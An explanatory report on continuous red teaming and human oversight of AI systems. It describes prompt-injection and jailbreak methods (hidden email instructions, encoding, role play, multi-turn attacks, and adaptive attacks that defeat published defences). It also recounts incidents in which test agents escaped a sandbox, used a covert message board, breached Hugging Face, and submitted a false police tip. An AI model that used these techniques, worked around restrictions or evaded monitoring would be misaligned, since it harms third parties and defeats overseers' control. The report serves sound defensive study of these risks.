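# Continuous red teaming and human oversight in managing AI security risks

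## What red teaming and human oversight mean

Red teaming an AI system means attacking it with its owner's permission, as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses. In continuous red teaming, testers repeat this throughout development and after release, whenever the system or the known attacks change. Human oversight means that people decide whether the system is fit for release and whether it may take its most consequential actions once it is running.

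Suppose a company gives its employees an assistant that can read their email, search their files and send messages for them. One employee asks it to summarise her unread mail, which includes a stranger's message with a line in white type on a white background. The line tells the assistant to find her latest tax documents and forward them to an outside address. If the assistant follows the instruction, the documents leave the company and she sees only a summary of her mail. The scenario is based on a hypothetical in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which describes how OpenAI defends its browser agent.

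In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that a single crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak a victim's internal files. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by the middle of 2024. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft completed its fix in May, the researchers published their findings in June, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

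A language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce more text. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, email or a code terminal. The software around the model gives it the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. The model replies with a command, such as opening the inbox. The software carries out the command, adds the emails to the model's input, and prompts the model for the next step. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces many of these systems' weaknesses to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Anyone who can email the user can therefore try to give the agent instructions.

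According to the software developer Simon Willison (2025), this is dangerous when a system combines access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker controls, and some way to send data out. The email assistant has all three by design. The way to send data out can be hard to spot. Copilot could not send email on its own, but in EchoLeak the data left when the program displaying Copilot's answer automatically loaded an image from the web.

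A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The stranger's email is an indirect prompt injection, because the instructions are in material that the model reads while working. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions in, perhaps to make the assistant reveal its developer's confidential settings. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as writing a fraudulent letter. The terms overlap. Vassilev and colleagues class jailbreaks among the attacks that users type in, but add that an indirect injection can use the same techniques.

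A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harm. The company could train the model to ignore instructions in incoming mail, or screen the mail with a classifier, which is a second program that sorts messages into suspicious and harmless. It could also forbid the assistant to write to outside addresses, or keep a log and have someone monitor it. EchoLeak got past three safeguards that Microsoft already had: a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed links from Copilot's answers, and a list of sites from which the answers could load content.

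### Three kinds of security failure

In EchoLeak, an outsider attacked the AI system and the victim was the system's user. Besides data theft, Vassilev and colleagues list attacks that make a system unavailable and attacks that turn it to the attacker's purposes. OpenAI demonstrated an attack of this last kind on its own browser agent. An email planted in the user's inbox contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it came across the email and sent the letter.

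A user can also attack other people with an AI system. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team built a working prototype of an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation with its victim. The team jailbroke a language model by assuring it that no user would be harmed, gave it advice on persuasion, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software.

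The remaining kind of failure involves no attacker: the system takes an unauthorised action while pursuing an authorised task. The employee might ask her assistant to book a meeting room, and the assistant, finding that her account lacks permission, might log in with a colleague's password that it found in an old email. Vassilev and colleagues exclude non-adversarial failures from their taxonomy. Bullwinkel and colleagues allow for them, since their scheme for describing attacks includes ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, though their examples concern harmful answers and images more than unauthorised actions. To look for such failures, a red team has to give the system ordinary tasks that it could complete through unauthorised shortcuts, so the phrase "as an adversary would" does not quite describe this testing.

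The distinction determines whose approval can serve as a check. The employee can refuse when her assistant asks whether to forward her tax documents or use her colleague's password. But a scammer will approve the next attempt, so the check against misuse has to come from the system's developer or operator.

### How red teaming differs from other tests

Penetration testing is older than AI red teaming and involves breaking into networks and applications through conventional software flaws, such as an outdated component or a password left in the code. A penetration tester who examined only the assistant's login page and servers could find no problems and still miss the attack through the stranger's email, which doesn't depend on such a flaw. A red teamer who tested only the model could just as easily miss a conventional flaw. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a video-processing application built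 on generative AI and found that an attacker could reach the service's internal resources without tricking a model, by uploading a malicious file that exploited an outdated video library. Their team looks for both kinds of weakness, so red teaming and penetration testing are less distinct in practice than their definitions suggest.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed method of scoring, which makes it easy to compare models but also limits what it can measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a safety benchmark measures kinds of harm that people already had in mind when they wrote it, and a model with new abilities may bring new ones. They explored the automated scam because newer models might be more persuasive than earlier chatbots. A benchmark also cannot account for every setting. The same model carries more risk when it summarises patient records than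 when it helps with short stories. Red teaming takes much more human effort, and its usual measure, the share of attacks that succeed, depends heavily on who attacked and how hard they tried. A red team's findings can later go into a benchmark.

Monitoring means watching the system in live use. It can catch real attackers, whom a red team can only imitate, but by then real data is at risk. Operators who keep logs can spot attempted injections, ban the accounts behind them and fix the weakness. OpenAI also uses the techniques it sees from outsiders in its own testing.

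Red teaming has to continue because its results go out of date. Vassilev and colleagues warn that an evaluation measures a model's weaknesses at one moment, and that new attacks or improved capabilities can change the result. An upgrade can itself create a weakness. Larger models, for instance, can often read base64, which encodes data as letters and digits, so an attacker can use it to hide instructions that a smaller model would not have understood. The people doing this work also don't expect to finish it. OpenAI thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the more modest goal of making an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain.

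### Who decides, and when

The usual terms for human oversight draw heavily on debates about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command (human in the loop), those that select targets and fire under an operator who can override them (human on the loop), and those that need no human at all (human out of the loop). The same terms now describe oversight of software. With a human in the loop, the email assistant drafts a message but sends it only after the employee approves it. With a human on the loop, the assistant sends messages by itself while an administrator watches the outgoing mail and can stop it.

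A person is on the loop if the action goes ahead when she does nothing, and in the loop if it waits for her. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which formally defines these arrangements, counts any mandatory sign-off as human in the loop, however routine it has become. The label therefore describes where the person stands in the process, and she may not read what she signs. Human Rights Watch based its classification partly on the quality of supervision, and treated a weapon as fully autonomous when the supervision was too limited to matter. Similarly, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, reserves the word "meaningful" for oversight that improves the system's decisions, and warns that simply adding a person does not ensure better outcomes.

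AI agents also change who the overseer is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the idea of the human in the loop to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and observes that agents now ask their own users for approval. Pilots train to supervise an autopilot, but the employee who only wanted her email assistant to summarize her mail now acts as a security control without such training.

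Before release, a few people judge the whole system using test results, ideally with time to read them. Once it is running, many more people judge single actions, often in seconds. The EDPS considers oversight during operation more consequential, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. But its examples are mostly systems that produce one recommendation per case, such as a decision on welfare benefits, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps on a single task. Designers therefore tend to require approval only for some actions. OpenAI's browser agent requests approval before it completes a purchase or sends an email. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a study of the written specifications that developers use to run coding agents with little supervision, found that 36 percent of them included human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive, financial,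 external or on a live system.

Requiring human approval only for selected actions leaves gaps. A confirmation request before every outgoing email would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot sent no email and the victim had nothing to approve. Testers and whoever decides on release are responsible for dealing with such leaks.

### From war games to AI companies

Red teaming takes its name from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. By the 1970s, computer security "tiger teams" were trying to break into the US military's own computers at its request. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team first worked on conventional software flaws and inputs that fool older kinds of machine learning, then expanded its work as products built on language models arrived, and had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024.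 The White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven leading AI companies in July 2023 and eight more that September to test their systems' security before release, partly with independent experts.

### The order of the work

Red teamers first send the email assistant hostile messages until one succeeds. Someone then has to fix the weakness. At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams develop the remedies. Next, the testers repeat the successful attack and try variations, because an attack that fails in one wording may succeed in another. The people responsible for release weigh the residual risk and can release the assistant, hold it back, or release it without the ability to write to outside addresses. After release, employees approve important messages and operators monitor the logs. If a new kind of attack appears in the logs, or the assistant's model is replaced,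 the red team tests it again.

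## Planning a test and keeping it contained

### Working back from the harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that red teams start from the potential impact of an attack, because the findings are then more likely to reflect real risks. The planners ask what the system can do and where people use it, pick the harms that matter most, and work back to the ways an attacker could cause them. If a red team instead tried known jailbreaks one by one on the email assistant, it might get the assistant to write an insult, which matters little, and never learn whether a stranger can make it forward tax documents.

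For the email assistant, one such harm is that private documents leave the company. This could happen in an email, through a link that the employee clicks or, as in EchoLeak, through an image that loads automatically. The attacker's instructions could reach the model in a message, an attachment, a shared file or a calendar invitation. Each combination of a way in and a way out is a path to test, unless the system makes it impossible. An assistant that cannot open attachments, for example, does not need to be tested with a poisoned one. More capable models need more testing, sometimes for unexpected reasons. When Microsoft's team tested the company's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which may also make them easier to jailbreak.

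Microsoft describes each attack with a scheme of five parts. Applied to the stranger's email, it looks like this:

| Part | What it records | The email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | The assistant, with its access to mail and files and its ability to send messages |
| Actor | The person whom the testers imitate | A stranger who knows the employee's address |
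| Tactics and techniques | The stages of the attack and the method used at each | Hide instructions in an email (indirect prompt injection), then have the assistant send data out |
| Weakness | Whatever makes the attack possible | The model confuses the mail it reads with instructions, and the assistant can write to outside addresses without approval |
| Impact | The resulting harm | The stranger receives the employee's tax documents |

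The testers also write down the exact steps that reproduce the attack, because they will need them to check a fix. In an example from Bullwinkel and colleagues, a scammer's hidden instruction makes an email assistant display a malicious link, and the impact depends on whether the link steals data or installs harmful software. One attack can exploit several weaknesses, and one weakness can need several fixes. If the company only stopped the assistant from writing to outside addresses, the scammer's link would still work.

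The scheme draws on the team's experience from over 80 operations covering more than 100 products. That experience is broad, but it comes from one company, and the team did not compare its method with an alternative, so the case for starting from the harm rests on practitioners' judgement.

A plan also has to define what counts as a successful attack. The testers of the email assistant could plant a dummy tax document containing a unique phrase and count the attack as successful if the phrase arrives at an outside address they control. The result is then clear, and no real document leaves the company.

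### What to attack, and with how much access

A red team can attack the model alone or the whole product. Testing the model alone is simpler, and a weakness in it may carry over to every product that uses it. But a filter in the product might stop the attack, and the product might offer attack paths that the bare model lacks, such as functions to call and user data to steal. In one Microsoft operation, the testers used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover the names of the system's internal functions. They then planted an indirect injection that made the system write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

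Testing only the product can also mislead. If a filter blocks every attempt, the testers don't learn whether the model behind it would have complied, and the company may later put the same model in a product with a weaker filter.

The planners must also decide how much the testers get to know. Testers who have only what a customer or a stranger would have produce realistic attacks, but in the short time available they may miss what a patient attacker would find in a year. Testers with inside knowledge, such as the source code and the developer's instructions to the model, can go straight to the likely weak points. With full access to the model, they can also calculate which inputs will break it. Some of their attacks may be out of an outsider's reach, so it is worth checking afterwards whether someone without that knowledge could repeat them.

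Testers can remove safeguards to see what the model could do if an attacker got past them. This reveals little about how the released product will behave. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide from the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensity to cause harm. A model that breaks into a network with its safeguards off might almost always refuse to do so in its released form, but a refusal does not show that it lacks the ability. Developers therefore need to test both. Removing safeguards also makes the test more dangerous.

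### Who does the testing

A company's own staff know the product, can test it at any stage and can see as much of it as the company allows. But their employer decides what becomes public and usually wants to release the product. Hired specialists bring skills the company lacks, but the company still sets their task and can restrict publication by contract.

A public competition draws many attackers with different ideas. It suits tests where attackers have only an outsider's access, since the organisers can hardly give thousands of strangers the source code. It is a poor way to test a dangerous unreleased model with its safeguards off. Competitors also tend to focus on what wins the prize, so if the prize is for making a chatbot say something forbidden, few will look for ways data might leak from an office assistant.

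Government institutes can get access to versions of AI models that the public cannot. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its general releases. When the test went wrong, the institute published its own account.

An embedded assessor is an outsider who works inside the company for weeks or months. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received in October access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

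OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI set out in September included time to fix findings before publication. Such a delay is reasonable because publishing an attack that still works helps attackers. A company could also use the delay to hold back bad news until after a launch, so an agreement should limit its length.

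The assignments differ in size. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by six people on whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them or their successors under control. Apollo also obtained the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly.

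Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing those limits. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Critics had already pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (MPR News, 2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise, but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them.

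The right to publish is little use to an assessor who sees too little to reach a conclusion. Under the published terms, METR's staff can see more at Anthropic than the assessors at OpenAI can, and Anthropic has less power than OpenAI to interfere with the assessors' reports. It is too early to compare what assessors have found under the two arrangements.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

A test can itself cause harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The account below draws on OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

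OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct connection to the internet. They installed software through Artifactory, a program that supplied packages from inside OpenAI's network.

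The trouble began during training on May 12, when an agent that lacked a file it needed for its task left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until Artifactory had become a message board. By May 26, agents had also exploited a flaw to make Artifactory fetch material from the internet for them. An internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time.

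On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run used another flaw to become administrators of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert after detecting a scan for open connections on the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents continued until their traffic caused an Artifactory outage on July 4. The responders then discovered that the agents had taken Artifactory over, so they shut it down, rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they knew about. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7.

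Early on July 8, agents reached the internet again. They also rebuilt the message board, this time by writing messages in the names of folders. Agents in several runs guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions to their tasks and tried to get them. On July 10 one agent found 14 users' access tokens, which work like passwords, in a public dataset on Hugging Face and shared them on the message board. The next morning an agent uploaded a dataset file built to make Hugging Face's server open one of its own internal files and return the contents, including passwords. Within twelve hours, an agent was running commands on the server. By July 13 the agents had run code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories.

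Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about separate actions directed at OpenAI's own systems. Staff connected these actions to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On July 20, they found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and told Hugging Face. OpenAI made the incident public the next day.

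That alert came 22 days after the missed opportunity on June 27, 11 days after the agents got back on the internet, and eight days after they first obtained passwords from Hugging Face's server. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

The tasks contributed to the problem. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 make up 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with a larger reasoning budget could also become more likely to take part, and OpenAI had given some agents a far larger budget than its products allow, to measure their maximum ability. Training had made the problem worse by sometimes rewarding agents for completing a task through an unauthorised shortcut.

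The missing safeguards also mattered. OpenAI later built a test from the incident. In that test, running the models with the software and instructions of OpenAI's coding product could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task to less than one percent of its earlier level. This supports OpenAI's view that its customers faced a much smaller risk, but the safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the original test did not protect Hugging Face. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that the testing was "totally normal" and that the models' capability had changed.

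OpenAI first blocked ExploitGym and removed Artifactory from the affected research environment. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It then set up two independent layers of network isolation for risky tests. It also began extending its monitoring of the models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also developing a mechanism that ends an evaluation if nobody responds.

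OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An earlier alert might not have prevented the breach, since on June 27 people received an alert, found the right evaluation and let it continue. The rule that staff must pause when they are unsure may be the more important change.

### Anthropic's tests on real systems

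Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had also broken into real systems. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

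Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 test transcripts, found three of the cases. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff came across a set the search had missed that included the fourth case, from January. Without the outside review, that case might have gone unnoticed for longer. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

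Claude's belief that it was in a simulation does not fully explain its behaviour. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. A tester therefore cannot count on the model to notice a containment failure and stop.

AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test that required the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Internet access was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time, but it has since changed that practice.

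These were all hacking tests, where planners expect aggressive behaviour. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported problems in a wider range of work. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and judged the impact minimal. Most cases involved what the company calls persistence, where Claude works around a restriction when it should stop.

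The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page did not describe the killer. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

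Planning a test from the harm is difficult because the planner has to think of the harm first. Whoever wrote these instructions had thought of several harms, but not lying to the police. The word "destructive" could have covered a false murder tip, but the model had to infer that.

Anthropic discovered the tip in its test logs on September 28, more than ten weeks after Claude sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7. The police then found that their system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm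 that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### What containment requires

Red teaming depends on the system owner's permission, and these cases show that planners need to ask whose systems a test can reach. Anthropic could authorise a test of Claude but not one on the police department's website. If an agent has to practise filling in forms, testers can build copies of websites or get a site owner's consent. If it has to read live pages, they can let it fetch them but block everything it tries to send. A technical block also guards against harms that nobody thought to forbid. Containment makes the test somewhat less realistic, since an agent may behave differently on a copy than on the real site.

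Testers should check the isolation before each run by trying to break out of it. Reading the configuration or taking a partner's word would not have been enough in Anthropic's four cases. The check must cover every service the agents can reach. OpenAI's sandbox had no direct internet access, but the agents got out through a program that did. Agents in separate runs should not share passwords or storage, because at OpenAI this sharing made one agent's discovery available to all the others. A check can miss an unknown flaw, so testers should have a second barrier that will hold if the first fails.

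Planners also need to test the task, because an impossible task or a broken but necessary tool gives a persistent agent a reason to look for another way to succeed. They can remove tasks that nobody can show to be solvable, let the agent report that it is stuck without losing points, and limit how long it may try. A time limit may hide some of a model's ability, so a test of maximum ability needs long runs and therefore stronger containment than an ordinary test.

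Testers can switch off the safeguards that affect a measurement and leave the others on. A test of hacking ability has to let the model attack its assigned target, but it can still block attacks on anything else. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment, or unexpected internet access, while the test is running. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A classifier can miss an escape, so this one should be a backup to the network barriers.

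Someone must have the authority to stop the test, and the plan should list the conditions under which they have to stop it. During an evaluation at OpenAI in June, an agent scanned the network and agents exchanged messages. Neither was part of the evaluation's design, and either could have been a stopping condition. If such conditions are written down beforehand, the person on call does not have to judge whether strange behaviour is serious enough to interrupt expensive work.

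Someone should read the logs soon after each run, because real-time monitoring will miss things. A reviewer who checked every form Claude submitted could have found the false tip within days. The plan should also name who will contact outsiders if the test affects them, and how quickly. Going by Novaknown's date for the discovery, the Philadelphia police heard about the false tip nine days after Anthropic discovered it.

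## Attacking the system by hand and by machine

### A session by hand

A tester who attacks the email assistant by hand starts with a guess about how it behaves. She might suspect that it gives extra weight to anything that looks like a notice from the company's IT department. She writes a fake notice containing a hidden instruction, sends it to the test inbox, and asks the assistant to summarise the mail. If the dummy tax document arrives at her outside address, the attack has worked.

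Most attempts fail, and the tester uses each failure to plan the next attempt. If the assistant warns the user about a suspicious message, it has detected the instruction, and she needs to disguise it better. If the assistant tries to forward the document and gets an error, it has followed the instruction, but a permission setting elsewhere in the product has stopped the attack. She can then look for another way to get the document out, such as a link or an image. A model may respond differently to the same input, so she repeats promising attempts to see how often they work. She records the exact wording, system version and result of every attempt so that colleagues can reproduce successful attacks and avoid repeating failed ones.

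*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers from AI companies, describes attacks by people and by programs as the same four-step loop. The attacker proposes an input, scores the response, selects the most promising attempts and updates the approach.

Testers draw on known kinds of attack. In many, the attacker claims false authority, for example by making an email look like it came from the developer or an administrator. In others, the attacker presents the harmful step as something the assistant must do before it can finish the user's task. An attacker can disguise an instruction by encoding, misspelling or translating it, or by placing it in an image. Users who want forbidden information often present the request as fiction or role play, or start with harmless questions and move towards the real one over several turns. The dataset published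 with *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) contains 537 conversations in which people gradually jailbroke a model, with about five prompts per conversation.

### Simple methods and optimised ones

Someone with full access to a model can also build an attack mathematically. They calculate the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, and use them to construct the attack piece by piece. This takes a lot of computing. GCG, a well-known method, uses about 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to produce a string of only 20 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most commercial systems don't give outsiders the access these attacks need.

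In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experience at Microsoft, basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model they tested, which accepts both text and images, usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when the testers wrote the same kind of instructions on top of a picture. Real attackers seem to have reached the same conclusion. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 web pages that had got past a machine-learning phishing filter, in which the attackers had used tricks such as cropping, masking and stretching a company's logo.

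Simple methods work well partly because the model is only one component of a product, and an attacker can combine weaknesses in several of them. In Microsoft's data-theft operation, the testers wrote all the injections by hand and went from the names of internal functions to a script that extracted private user data. A tester who judged each finding separately might have dismissed the function names, which are harmless by themselves. A gradient calculation on the model alone would not have found this path, because much of it lay outside the model.

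Microsoft's evidence is practitioners' experience, not a controlled comparison, but Nasr and colleagues came to a similar view. They consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on text, even though their gradient-based attack on one defence reached a 96 percent success rate, close to the 98 percent they reached with a method that works on ordinary text.

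### Replaying attacks and varying them

The simplest way to automate an attack is to store it and replay it. Whenever the email assistant changes, a program can send it several hundred old injections and count how many work. Replay takes little effort and gives every version the same test. It also catches old weaknesses that return. Testers call a stored attack used this way a regression test.

A replayed attack cannot adapt to what the system does, so a good result can be badly misleading. Nasr and colleagues showed this with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work and comes across injected instructions. In the cases they tested, AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, but a program that revised its injections after each failure succeeded in 75 percent of those cases.

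Other tools vary the attacks and score the results. Microsoft's team built one, PyRIT, and released it as open-source software. It combines collections of prompts, converters that rewrite them, for instance in another encoding, and ready-made attack strategies. In some of these strategies, a second language model with its safeguards removed tries to jailbreak the target. Scorers then judge the replies. A tester who wants the email assistant to reveal its confidential settings can state that goal, have PyRIT generate and send hundreds of variations, and read only the replies that score highly. She can also send each variation many times to estimate how often it works. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, PyRIT moved the team from fully manual testing to testing supported by automation.

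For a long time, machine-written attacks were not very good. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes automated testers that often repeated known strategies, or produced new ones that didn't work. The 2024 study of gradual jailbreaks concluded that withstanding the automated attacks of the time did not show that a defence would hold up in real use.

### Twelve defences and the attackers who adapted

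In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers' attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions or markers keep the model on the user's task | Above 95% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching; 98% against RPO |
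| Training | The model learns from examples of attacks | 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ; 96% against MetaSecAlign |
| Filtering | A separate classifier looks for attacks | 90% or more against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor; 71% against PIGuard |
| Secret knowledge | A hidden check reveals whether the input has changed the model's behaviour | Above 80% against Data Sentinel, measured as accuracy on the attacker's task; 95% against MELON |

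The earlier tests used fixed lists of attacks, or general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence. MetaSecAlign's developers, for instance, reported a 2 percent success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96 percent of the time.

The researchers used a search program against eight of the defences. A language model proposed several new versions of an injection, the program tried them on the target, and another model commented on the results and scored them from 1 to 10. The program fed the best attempts and some random ones into the next round, and it could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. The researchers attacked the other four defences with a model trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it does more of whatever earned a reward. They also gave this model the method section of the paper describing the defence.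 For the human attacks, they held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors typed injections into a web page and watched the agent's actions.

The attack on MELON, a defence against injections, shows how attackers can adapt. MELON runs the agent twice, first on the user's real request and then with an instruction only to summarise the material the agent read. If the agent takes the same actions both times, the material must contain instructions that caused them, and MELON raises an alarm. Without any information about MELON, the search program still succeeded in 76 percent of cases on one model, because it happened to find injections that worked only in the first run. When the researchers gave it a description of how MELON works, it soon wrote injections that told the agent to behave innocently whenever its task was to summarise, and the success rate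 rose to 95 percent.

The filters, by contrast, failed because many successful injections read like ordinary office notes about a new procedure. A filter strict enough to block them would also block a lot of legitimate mail. PIGuard, which held up best, already had this problem. With it in place, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, down from 74 percent without a defence.

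A defence that the search program beat can still be useful, because the program needed only one working injection per scenario and a defence can make that injection harder to find. In the human competition, MELON cut the share of submissions that succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1 to 0.4 percent. The competition's rates are noisy, though. Against a smaller Gemini model, the success rate was higher with Spotlighting than without it, perhaps because different people made the attempts. The underlying model also made a large difference. Against GPT-5 Mini protected by Spotlighting, the search succeeded in only 47 percent of cases, although the researchers expect a bigger budget would raise this.

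They also left out defences that make an agent commit to a plan before reading outside material. Injected text cannot change such a plan, so the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. But these defences suit only a limited set of tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

Red teams need to test a defence against attackers who know how it works and can change their methods. A company that tests a new mail filter only on last year's injections won't find out whether it blocks new ones. Nasr and colleagues advise companies to give human testers the details of every defence in the system. Even then, a test can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

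### Training a model to attack

Reinforcement learning has since become central to OpenAI's red teaming. In December 2025 the company described an automated attacker it had trained to find prompt injections against its browser agent. The attacker could test each idea in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator returned a full record of the agent's simulated reasoning and actions, which the attacker used to revise the injection. Outside attackers cannot see that reasoning, and OpenAI hoped this advantage would help it find weaknesses first.

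OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because a serious attack may succeed only after a long series of actions, with little sign of progress along the way. The trained attacker could steer the browser agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. It also used strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in external reports.

OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, applies the idea on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe training GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, to attack. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent commercial models.

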